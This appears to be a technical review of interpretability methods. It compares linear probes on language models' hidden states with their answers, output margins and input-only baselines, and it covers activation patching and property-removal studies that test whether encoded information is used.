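| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.469 | 0.198 | 0.703 |

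The ratio is not corrected for guessing, which gets half the items right. Gemma-4 E4B has the highest ratio only because its answers and its best probe both score close to 0.5. The ratio and the surplus can also lead to opposite conclusions. Both fell between the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-0.6B, but a lower surplus suggests a narrower gap, while a lower ratio suggests a wider one. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning harms the answers more than the encoding "in percentage terms". In absolute terms, the probe's score fell more, by 0.105 compared with 0.084 for the answers.

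The largest gap came from Qwen3-0.6B Instruct on subject-control sentences in the question format, where the answers scored 0.250 and the best probe scored 0.903. With the larger Qwen3-14B Instruct, the gap almost closed for object-control paraphrases (0.958 against 1.000) but not for subject-control ones (0.583 against 1.000). Lu and colleagues suggest that the models encode who is to leave but choose the nearest noun by default when they answer.

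The small models' answers fit the nearest-noun explanation poorly. A model that simply preferred the nearer noun would choose it at similar rates in subject-control and object-control questions. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose it in 18 of 24 subject-control questions, where the nearer noun is the wrong answer, but in only 14 of 24 object-control questions, where it is the right one. The base version had its largest gap on object-control questions, where its answers scored 0.375 and the probe scored 0.917, even though choosing the nearer noun would have given the correct answers.

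### How much of the surplus survives

The surplus is the best probe's score minus the model's average score across formats. If the model's score also came from its better format, the surplus for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct would be 0.833 − 0.604 = 0.229 instead of 0.323. Taking the maximum over many probes also inflates the surplus by chance. If 20 independent probes all guessed on 48 items, the best of them would score about 0.63 on average. This is only a rough guide because probes on neighbouring layers are far from independent, but the best probes for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct and Gemma-4 E4B did no better. The study's main regularity, that answers score no higher than the output map and the output map no higher than the probe, is partly a product of the method, because the answers are scored without any choice of layer, the output map at its best layer, and the probe at its best layer with its best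 combination of inputs.

The advantage gained by choosing the layer by its test score, rather than on separate data, depends on the dataset. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed networks that process recordings of electrical brain activity. Choosing the layer this way raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. It also reversed the result in 9 of 36 comparisons between the best layer and the output layer. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found an advantage of only 0.001 to 0.019 in spelling tasks with about 800 examples each. Luck can have a much larger effect with 48 items, where Lu and colleagues estimate that the 95 per cent confidence intervals for individual accuracies are 0.23 to 0.42 wide.

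A more serious problem is that the main verb alone determines the right answer. All eight German subject-control sentences use "versprach" ("promised"), and four of the eight English ones use "promised". When the probe is tested on one of these sentences, its training set already includes the same verb with the same label. Lu and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, reported in an appendix, in which they removed every sentence with a given main verb from the training set and then tested the probe on those sentences. For Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the probe's accuracy on subject control fell from 0.903 to 0.472, no better than guessing. Accuracy on subject control fell by more than 0.4 in all six smaller models.

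A rule that uses no network would do about as well as the original probe. The rule answers "subject" if the main verb also occurs in another subject-control sentence, and "object" otherwise. Based on the verb counts in the study, it would get roughly 41 to 44 of the 48 sentences right, while the best probe on Qwen3-0.6B Instruct got 40. The gap between 0.250 and 0.903 is therefore not evidence that the model identifies who is to leave.

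Only the probe on Qwen3-14B Instruct passed the stricter test, with an accuracy of 0.972 on verbs left out of its training set. The model's hidden states apparently group verbs by the kind of control they impose. However, the training set still contained translations of the missing verb, such as "promised" for "versprach", so the probe may have needed only a similarity between words with the same meaning. Most of this model's largest gap disappears when the test averages over both orders of the options. In two such versions, the model's accuracy on subject control was 0.938 and 0.958, compared with 0.583 in the original paraphrase format. Lu and colleagues dismiss option order as an explanation because the gap persists in the 0.6B model, but that model's probe fails the verb test.

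The 14B model still has a gap in the question format, where it got 5 of 24 subject-control sentences wrong. It is hard to tell from one prompt whether the model or the format causes such a gap. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models about causes in imaginary worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The probes scored at least 0.969 on every model, while yes/no answers scored between 0.350 and 0.525. Layer selection cannot explain this result, because they chose the probe's layer on separate questions. But Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.263 to 0.988 when it chose between two labelled arrows, one for each direction of cause, instead of answering yes or no, so it was able to express the answers that its yes/no replies got wrong.

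Lu and colleagues also tested how changing the hidden states affected the models' answers. Pushing the states of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the probe's direction corrected none of its 18 wrong answers to subject-control questions, at any strength they tried. Copying in hidden states from another sentence worked better. States from a sentence the model had answered correctly repaired up to 37 percentage points more answers than states from one it got wrong. In two base models, the effect peaked at or near the layer where the probe did best, and in two instruct models it peaked ten layers later.

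They infer that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information to later layers. But a state copied from a late layer may already contain the other sentence's answer, rather than the information that led to it. The pattern is also erratic across layers. For object-control questions in the same small model, states from correctly answered sentences did 35 points worse than the others at layers 22 to 24, and 35 points better at layer 26.

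### Reading the relations in a technical drawing

Liang and colleagues worked with far more data and stronger controls. They took engineering sketches from a public collection and wrote each one out as text, listing its lines, circles and points with their coordinates but leaving out the designer's constraints. Eight language models read the text, and the study scored three tasks in macro-F1:

- **Pair probe.** A linear probe reads the hidden states of two shapes and chooses among seven relations, such as "parallel" or "tangent", and "no constraint".
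- **Whole-drawing probe.** A linear probe reads the average hidden state of all the shapes and predicts whether the drawing has too few constraints to fix its shape, just enough, or too many.
- **Pair answer.** The model completes a line of the form "Constraint(Ei,Ej) =", and its answer is whichever of the eight labels has the highest-scoring first token.

The study's dissociation index compares the two probe tasks. It measures how much more pretraining adds to the pair probe than to the whole-drawing probe:

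DI = (pair, trained − pair, untrained) − (whole, trained − whole, untrained)

All four scores come from the layer at which the pair probe does best on the trained model. For Mistral 7B,

DI = (0.720 − 0.546) − (0.728 − 0.682) = 0.174 − 0.046 = 0.128

The matched gap is the pair probe's score minus the pair answer's score on the same 2,000 pairs. For Mistral, it is 0.714 − 0.028 = 0.686.

| Model | Dissociation index | Pair probe, untrained copy | Pair probe | Pair answer | Matched gap |
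|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.145 | 0.489 | 0.683 | 0.095 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.164 | 0.483 | 0.699 | 0.072 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.169 | 0.475 | 0.691 | 0.089 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.152 | 0.516 | 0.709 | 0.257 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.143 | 0.521 | 0.725 | 0.344 | 0.381 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.128 | 0.546 | 0.714 | 0.028 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.140 | 0.531 | 0.716 | 0.141 | 0.575 |
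| OLMo 3 7B | 0.169 | 0.509 | 0.716 | 0.129 | 0.587 |

The formula for the dissociation index does not include the models' answers, so the index does not measure the gap between what models encode and what they answer. Mistral has the smallest index but the largest matched gap. The index is positive mainly because untrained copies of the models already score 0.676 to 0.690 on the whole-drawing task, which leaves little for pretraining to add. The labels for that task come from a simple count of constraints that can misjudge redundant ones, so label errors may also limit the trained models' scores.

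The matched gap is closer to the recoverability surplus, but differences in how the models distribute their answers inflate the gap. Mistral answered "coincident" for 99.8 per cent of pairs. If a model always gives the same one of eight equally common labels, its F1 is 0.222 for that label and zero for the rest, so its macro-F1 is 0.222 / 8 = 0.028, which matches Mistral's score. Random guessing would have scored about 0.125. Liang and colleagues tried to correct for such preferences by measuring how much each model favours each label when the prompt contains no geometry. This raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380 and left gaps of 0.345 to 0.562. Showing Qwen2.5-3B four solved examples helped less, raising its score from 0.089 to 0.138.

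Even the corrected gaps do not measure what the models have learned, because an untrained copy that guessed at random would have a matched gap between 0.35 and 0.42. For Qwen3.5-9B, that gap would be 0.521 − 0.125 = 0.396, slightly more than the trained model's 0.381.

### When the input alone is enough

Gradient-boosted trees given only the raw coordinates matched the pair probes, so the relations can be computed from the prompt without a language model. The probes could therefore outscore the model's answers even if its activations only preserved the coordinates. Their accuracy does not show that the model has worked out the relations and withheld them, which is what the phrase "encoded but not expressed" suggests.

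Pretraining makes the relations easier for a linear probe to read, adding 0.174 to 0.220 to the pair probe's score, depending on the model. Part of this gain depends on the order in which the text lists the shapes. Shuffling the shapes lowered the trained models' scores by 0.107 to 0.129, but the scores stayed above those of untrained copies that read the shapes in their usual order.

Equal scores do not prove that the trees and the probes succeed on the same pairs. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a test for this. With B as the baseline features, here the raw coordinates, and h as the hidden state, it calculates

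score of a probe on B and h together − score of a probe on B alone

This method counts only what a hidden state adds to the input. Applying it to the drawings would show whether the models contribute anything that the same kind of probe cannot get from the coordinates alone.

Other studies have reached or nearly reached the wrong conclusion for lack of such a baseline. Acharya and colleagues tested whether hidden states still reveal a word's last letter when the prompt does not ask for it. Half the signal seemed to remain when they compared the probe with always giving the most common answer, but none remained when they compared it with predictors given only the word's length and its unordered set of letters. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three types of reasoning perfectly, but the format of the problems fully explained this result.

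If a classifier given only the input does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no longer a reason to think the model had already found the answer. The model's wrong answers still count against it, and if anything they are more striking, because the prompt contained what the model needed.

### What 400 examples change

The pair probe could train on up to 90,000 labelled pairs, while the model answered without any. Acharya and colleagues warn about the same imbalance in their spelling tasks, where the probe learned from hundreds of examples and the model saw three. Liang and colleagues equalized the training data for three models by giving 400 labelled pairs to a linear probe, the boosted trees and the model itself. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

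| Model | Answers before fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning | Probe | Trees on raw coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.089 | 0.637 | 0.611 | 0.484 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.141 | 0.680 | 0.627 | 0.475 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.129 | 0.699 | 0.624 | 0.475 |

After fine-tuning with equal labels, the models answered at least as well as the probe. Much of the matched gap may therefore come from the difference in training rather than from a block between hidden states and output. But success after fine-tuning does not show that the relations were usable beforehand.

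The comparison between the probe and the trees is the study's best evidence that pretraining gives the models useful geometric features. The two scored equally well with plentiful data, but the probe led by 0.13 to 0.15 with 400 examples. The trained hidden states evidently make the relations easier to learn. The study did not include an untrained network with the same 400 examples, which would show how much of that lead comes from pretraining.

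### Interventions on the drawings

Liang and colleagues also patched hidden states, but measured the effect on the probe instead of the model's answer. They added strong noise to the input for one shape and kept the 127 to 147 pairs per model on which this changed the probe's prediction. Then they restored the shape's original hidden state at one layer. Restoring it at layer 4 brought back the original prediction in 75 to 84 per cent of cases, compared with 44 to 58 per cent at the layer the probe reads.

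The experiment measures the probe's prediction, so it shows that information about a shape travels from early layers to the layer where the probe finds it. It does not test whether the model uses that information. In the final condition, the probe directly receives the clean state of one of its two shapes, so some recovery is almost inevitable.

The steering experiment did measure the models' answers. Liang and colleagues took the average hidden state for parallel pairs, subtracted the average for unconstrained pairs, and added the resulting direction to the states of new unconstrained pairs. At the highest strength, at most 7 per cent of answers changed to "parallel", and random directions did about as well. The intervention was strong enough to affect the output. At layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, it changed 87.5 per cent of the answers, compared with 32.1 per cent for random directions, but hardly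 ever to the intended label. Evidently, a direction that separates two relations on average can change a model's answers without shifting them towards the intended relation.

### Conclusions that each design supports

Lu and colleagues' study is the better test of influence on behaviour because its interventions act on the models' own answers. However, its scores are hard to interpret without untrained networks or an input-only classifier as baselines, and for most of its models the verb test removes the evidence that the hidden states encode control at all. Its data support a narrower finding about Qwen3-14B Instruct. This model encodes a distinction between types of verb that carries over to unfamiliar verbs, and whether its answers reflect that distinction depends heavily on how the prompt presents the choice.

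Liang and colleagues can tell how much of a probe's score comes from pretraining, and they test on thousands of pairs, so luck in choosing the layer is a minor concern. They also show that the models cannot reliably report the relations without some training on the labels. Their experiments do not establish that any model uses the relations the probe finds.

Both scores, unlike K, compare a probe with a single chosen answer. The information can reach the output even when that choice is wrong, as with a model biased towards "yes". Mistral almost always answers "coincident", but its scores for the eight labels could still reflect the relations. A researcher could test this by training a classifier on those scores, with the same examples as the probe, and comparing the two. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) made this comparison on a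 different task, in which Pythia-1.4B had to recall which of several items the prompt had paired with a name. On the 193 test questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a classifier using the final hidden state had no detectable advantage over one using only the scores of the candidate answers.

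## A logic test in which most of the gap was a misplaced threshold

A model can answer YES to every question and still give YES a higher score when it is correct. Villuri and colleagues measured this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning, such as a negation. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right half the time. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

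The conclusions came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure missing from its training set. A score based on word overlap between a conclusion and its premises had an AUC of only 0.759. But when the researchers removed the premises from the input, a probe still reached 0.817, probably because many of the edited conclusions sound odd on their own. Its AUC on negated conclusions was 0.933. The results on invalid conclusions that use exactly the words of a valid one, with the roles swapped, are better evidence that the hidden states reflect the logic. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

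### The output margin

For a yes/no question, the output margin is

m = z_YES − z_NO

where z_YES and z_NO are the scores that the model gives to the two words. The model answers YES if m is above zero. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, so m is one too. The margin is therefore a linear readout, like a probe, but its weights come from the model's own training and its cut-off is fixed at zero.

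Qwen3-0.6B's margin was positive for every conclusion but tended to be larger for valid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. Most of what the probe found had thus reached the output scores. It did not show in the answers because all the margins lay far above the cut-off. Villuri and colleagues express the distance as

offset = (mean of m) / (standard deviation of m)

which was 4.6. Here is an invented example of six conclusions with the same offset:

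| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the cut-off at 0 | Answer with the cut-off at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6.6 | YES (right) | YES (right) |
| Valid | 5.8 | YES (right) | YES (right) |
| Invalid | 5.2 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Valid | 5.0 | YES (right) | YES (right) |
| Invalid | 4.1 | YES (wrong) | NO (right) |
| Invalid | 3.3 | YES (wrong) | NO (right) |
| Correct answers | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

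Dividing the mean margin of 5.0 by the standard deviation of 1.08 gives the offset of 4.6. The valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, so the AUC is 0.89. Subtracting 4.5 from every margin leaves the order and the AUC unchanged but raises accuracy from 50 to 83 per cent.

How much accuracy a better cut-off can recover depends on how far the two groups overlap. Suppose that the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, and that d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations of one curve. Then

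AUC = Φ(d′/√2), best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. Villuri and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.72, for which the formulas give an AUC of 0.888 and a best accuracy of 80.5 per cent.

### Repair by one number

To correct the threshold, Villuri and colleagues subtracted a constant from every margin. They chose the constant using 29 of the structures and tested it on the thirtieth, and accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent. The constant was about 2.93 whichever structure they left out. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and requires no labels, only the assumption that half the conclusions are valid.

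Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. With four examples, the model got 81.4 per cent right and its offset dropped from 4.64 to 0.01, while the AUC of its margin barely moved, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem mainly to have shown the model how often to answer YES, although they also reordered some of the conclusions (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent. No single cut-off on the original margins comes close to that, so the written reasoning probably did some of the inference.

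The right constant depends on the prompt as much as on the model. A constant chosen for one phrasing of the question and applied to another gave 77 to 83 per cent where the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63 to 75 per cent where the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. An older method, which estimates the bias by putting meaningless placeholders in the prompt, reached only 55.9 per cent. *RBCorr* (2026), which corrects response bias from a model's output probabilities, likewise reports that these probabilities depend heavily on the model, dataset and prompt format.

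Villuri and colleagues also varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The other 30 used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not, and there a misplaced threshold does not explain the gap. With one order of the options, the margin of the 4B model had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Moving the threshold leaves the accuracy of such a model at about 50 per cent. Reversing the sign of the margin would give an AUC of 0.97, so the output did contain the information, but it was attached to the wrong symbols.

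### Three regimes

Accuracy, margin and probe draw on the same computation at different points, and the notion of usable information makes them comparable. It is the improvement that a source of information brings to the best predictor of a given kind:

usable information = (lowest loss without the source) − (lowest loss with the source)

Guessing whether a conclusion is valid gives a loss of one bit. A reply that is always YES does not reduce that loss. The margin reduces it for a predictor that can choose its own threshold, and the hidden state may reduce it further for a linear classifier. Usable information depends on what the predictor can do, so it can grow from one layer to the next.

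Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes behind poor answers. In the miscalibrated regime, the margin ranks the items well but the cut-off is in the wrong place. In the concealed regime, a probe does clearly better than the margin, so the hidden states contain information that the two output scores lack. In the undetected regime, neither the margin nor the probe does well. This doesn't show that the information is absent, since a nonlinear probe, or one at another token position, might still detect it.

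A maze task supplied examples of the last two. The researchers built its false statements so that they could not be told from true ones by wording alone, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500.

| Test of Qwen3-0.6B | Answers | Margin, AUC | Probe, AUC | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | All YES | 0.887 | 0.964 | Mostly miscalibrated |
| Mazes of 2–3 steps | All YES | 0.587 | 0.704 | Weak signal, partly concealed |
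| Mazes of 4–6 steps | All YES | 0.538 | 0.581 | Undetected |

The hard mazes are a useful check on the method, because a probe with 1,600 labelled trials could have produced a large gap from irrelevant features but did not. Its AUC of 0.581 is still more than five standard errors above guessing if the trials are independent, so there was probably a weak signal to find. In the easy mazes, the margin accounted for less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing (0.087 of 0.204), compared with more than four-fifths in the logic test. The same model answered YES every time in both tasks, but the misplaced threshold was the main fault in the logic test and only a minor one in the easy mazes.

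### What remains for internal access

In larger models, the threshold mostly corrected itself.

| Logic test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the higher-scoring word, YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| The same with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
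| Advantage of the probe, AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free replies were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO. Of the rest, 93.7 per cent were right. Anyone comparing a probe with the free replies would have counted those 113 as hidden knowledge.

For the 0.6B model, both parts of the gap can be measured in accuracy. The probe was 89.8 per cent accurate and the model's answers were 50.0 per cent accurate, a gap of 39.8 points. The new cut-off accounts for 31.0 of those points, which leaves 8.8 for the probe. Even those 8.8 points may not be concealed knowledge, because the probe learned a whole set of weights from labelled conclusions, whereas the new cut-off was a single fitted number. At 8B, the remainder is barely distinguishable from zero (confidence interval 0.0001 to 0.019). The decline with model size is also not a clean comparison,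 because the probe read the answer token in the smallest model and the last input token in the other two.

A small advantage in AUC can still matter for individual errors. The 4B model got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe got 52 of these (63.4 per cent) right. But overall the probe was right only about 22 more times than the model, so it must also have got about 30 conclusions wrong that the model got right.

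Larger models can have misplaced thresholds too. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models whether one person stood to the left or right of another, given a shuffled list of neighbours. GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78 per cent of the questions, although yes was the correct answer to only half of them, and its accuracy was 70.9 per cent. These figures imply that it said yes to about 99 per cent of the questions where yes was correct and to 57 per cent of those where it was wrong. With "front" and "behind" in place of "left" and "right", it scored 93.1 per cent. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found extreme preferences in current models, for yes in some and for no in others.

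Whether a better cut-off would help depends on the source of a model's preference for one answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a one-word reply combines the model's verdict, a preference for the word itself and a preference for whichever option comes first. The mixture differed among ten leading models. Shifting the cut-off by a constant can remove a preference for a word, but not one that varies with the layout of each question.

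### When the model writes its own conclusion

Villuri and colleagues had started with a more usual design, in which the model writes a conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is correct. The probes seemed to work, but they did no better than a surface-feature baseline. This baseline was a classifier that needed no access to the model and used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness.

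With labels from a simple keyword rule, the baseline had an AUC of 0.870 and the hidden states 0.856. The researchers then had two stronger language models judge the conclusions. Under their stricter standard, the share of correct conclusions fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent, and for the 4B model the baseline scored 0.947 against 0.818 for the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the baseline did not help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text. The keyword labels partly depended on the same visible features, which inflated the score of any probe that picked them up.

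Baselines that use only a model's output do not always beat the probe, but they account for much of its apparent success. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 for a probe on written reasoning and 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that reads only the text. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of programs that write code, the probe scored 0.842 and a simple measure of output confidence scored 0.838 for one model. For another model, the confidence measure scored higher, at 0.703 to the probe's 0.677. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, compared 14 models and found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3 per cent of the probe signal on average. The remaining signal varied with architecture and training, and readouts of the output could not recover it.

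### Open factual questions

The question "Who makes the Volvo B58?" has no YES and NO scores to subtract, so it has no margin in this sense. A misplaced cut-off also cannot explain the 40 per cent gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on facts, since K depends only on the order of the answers. A different offset for each answer could matter, because long or unusual names are less probable than common ones whatever the question. Correcting for this would take one number per name, such as its likelihood when the prompt leaves out the question. The logic test gives a reason to try such corrections before calling the knowledge hidden, but it does not show that they would close the gap.

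The logic test also differs from factual questions in that the premises given to the model settle the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's hidden states must encode its decision to refuse a question, since they produce it, but need not encode whether an answer is factually correct. In its experiments, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness over features of the prompt by about three percentage points or less, a gain within the noise.

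Much of what a probe predicts can be predicted from the wording of the question alone. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would give inconsistent answers when asked the same factual question ten times. At the first layer where the probes worked, a classifier that saw only the words of the question matched or beat them in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset. At their best layers, the probes were ahead in all 11, by an average of 0.07 in AUC. Some of that lead is luck, because the best of 21 depths was picked using the same questions on which the lead was measured. The results also concern consistency rather than correctness.

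Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to the AUC of a classifier that already has the prompt, the answer, the full text, token scores and the agreement between repeated samples. Conditional probing similarly measures what hidden states add to the input. On an open task that asked for the catalogue codes of security weaknesses and attack techniques, hidden states added 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions, they added 0.029 and 0.060. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the classifier also had the explanations that Llama wrote next to its answers.

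If probes were most useful where no simple margin exists, one might expect the opposite. But the open task was unusual, because an answer counted as an error only if it contained a code that does not exist. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the codes reached 0.983. The same codes could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier could memorize which ones were invented. The result shows that a strong baseline leaves little room for improvement, but it has little bearing on questions such as who wrote a book.

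Two findings favour the probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states early in a model's reasoning add little across questions once the baseline includes difficulty, but still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which is the comparison Gekhman and colleagues make. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) estimated economic statistics from hidden states with a linear model trained on only a few dozen labelled examples. In language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, the linear model's estimates were often more accurate than the numbers the language model wrote, especially for less common statistics. A language model that always guesses too high would also produce such a gap, and the same labels could be used to rescale its written answers. However, the method also beat the written answers without labels for the statistic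 in question, which simple rescaling would not easily explain.

### A large gain over a weak baseline

How useful hidden states look also depends on the output score they are compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states pointed in that direction. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 48 to 80 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, and from 39.5 to 81.2 per cent on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. They concluded that the models' hidden states contain a signal of correctness that their outputs do not reflect.

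The lower figures came from scoring each answer by its average log-probability per token, given the question but not the other options. A fairer baseline would list all the options in the prompt and have the model answer with a letter. The direction also relied on 50 labelled questions, while the log-probabilities used none. The gains therefore do not show that the outputs lack the information.

On TruthfulQA, a direction derived from the science questions improved the accuracy of three smaller models by only 5 to 13 points, and most of the gain required 50 examples from TruthfulQA. The direction may therefore reflect the typical style of true answers in that dataset. A classifier trained on the answers alone would show whether it does.

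The method did not help on open questions. A model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and the direction from the science questions was used to select one. The selected answer was right 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the model's ordinary answer and 46.7 per cent if a correct answer had been selected whenever there was one. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the failure to the difference in format, because the direction came from short answers and the model wrote long ones.

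## Changing internal states to test whether encoded information is used

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers, and beat every reasonable baseline, by decoding information that the model doesn't use to produce those answers. The only way to test whether the model uses the information is to change its hidden states. Two studies from 2020 showed that decodability and use are only loosely related.

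### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary examples. They then used a probe to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

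Much of the signal came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier program had learned from other text. With random initial vectors, the scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent but stayed above chance and nearly equal.

In a second experiment, networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to this task, yet a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less clearly, so incidental information may persist mainly in networks with spare capacity.

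### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how well it could still predict a missing word. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

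BERT's normal accuracy was 57.0 per cent on the text used for the first three properties in the table and 57.7 per cent on the text used for the last three.

| Property | Most common label | Probe | Directions deleted | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2% | 78.3% | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
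| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8% | 84.4% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 90.7% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.5% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.2% | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The probe for the start of a phrase was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but deleting that property lowered word accuracy by less than one point. The probe for names beat the same kind of baseline by less than five points, yet deleting that property lowered word accuracy by nine. A probe's lead over its baseline is therefore a poor guide to how much the output depends on the property.

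The first row is not evidence about grammatical relations, because both deletions removed almost all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states. The effect of removing part-of-speech information is more convincing because it was much larger for some kinds of words than others. With the 12-type version, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on words such as "the" and "a", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns.

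Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the deletions had removed other information. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent, well above the original model's 57.0. However, this recovery does not rule out other damage, because the labels describe the missing word and would help even an undamaged model.

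### Swapping states between inputs

Deletion tests whether a property matters. To test what a hidden state contributes, researchers can replace it with the state from another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to compare a network with a simple algorithm that might explain it. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that one location inside it holds the sum of the first two. They run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the state at that location, and insert it there while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

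This is activation patching with an exact prediction, and its technical name is an interchange intervention. The usual score is

interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (all swaps tested)

A network can have perfect task accuracy and a lower score on this test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1:

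h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1

The network is right on all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. If we run the network on (0, 1) but take h₁ from a run on (1, 0), both states should stand for 1, so the output should be "true". But h₁ + h₂ is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and the network outputs "false". Three of the 16 possible swaps of h₁ give the wrong output, for a score of 81.25 per cent.

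That result is less impressive than it sounds because most swaps do not change the correct output, so a swap with no effect would score 75 per cent here. Interchange intervention accuracy needs a baseline as much as probe accuracy does. *PLOT* (2026) still uses essentially the same score, but defines matching outputs according to the task.

### Ten apples

Llama-3.2-1B outputs 8 and Llama-3.2-3B outputs 14 when prompted to count how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* that such models encode the right count, but one late MLP block overwrites it with a fixed wrong number.

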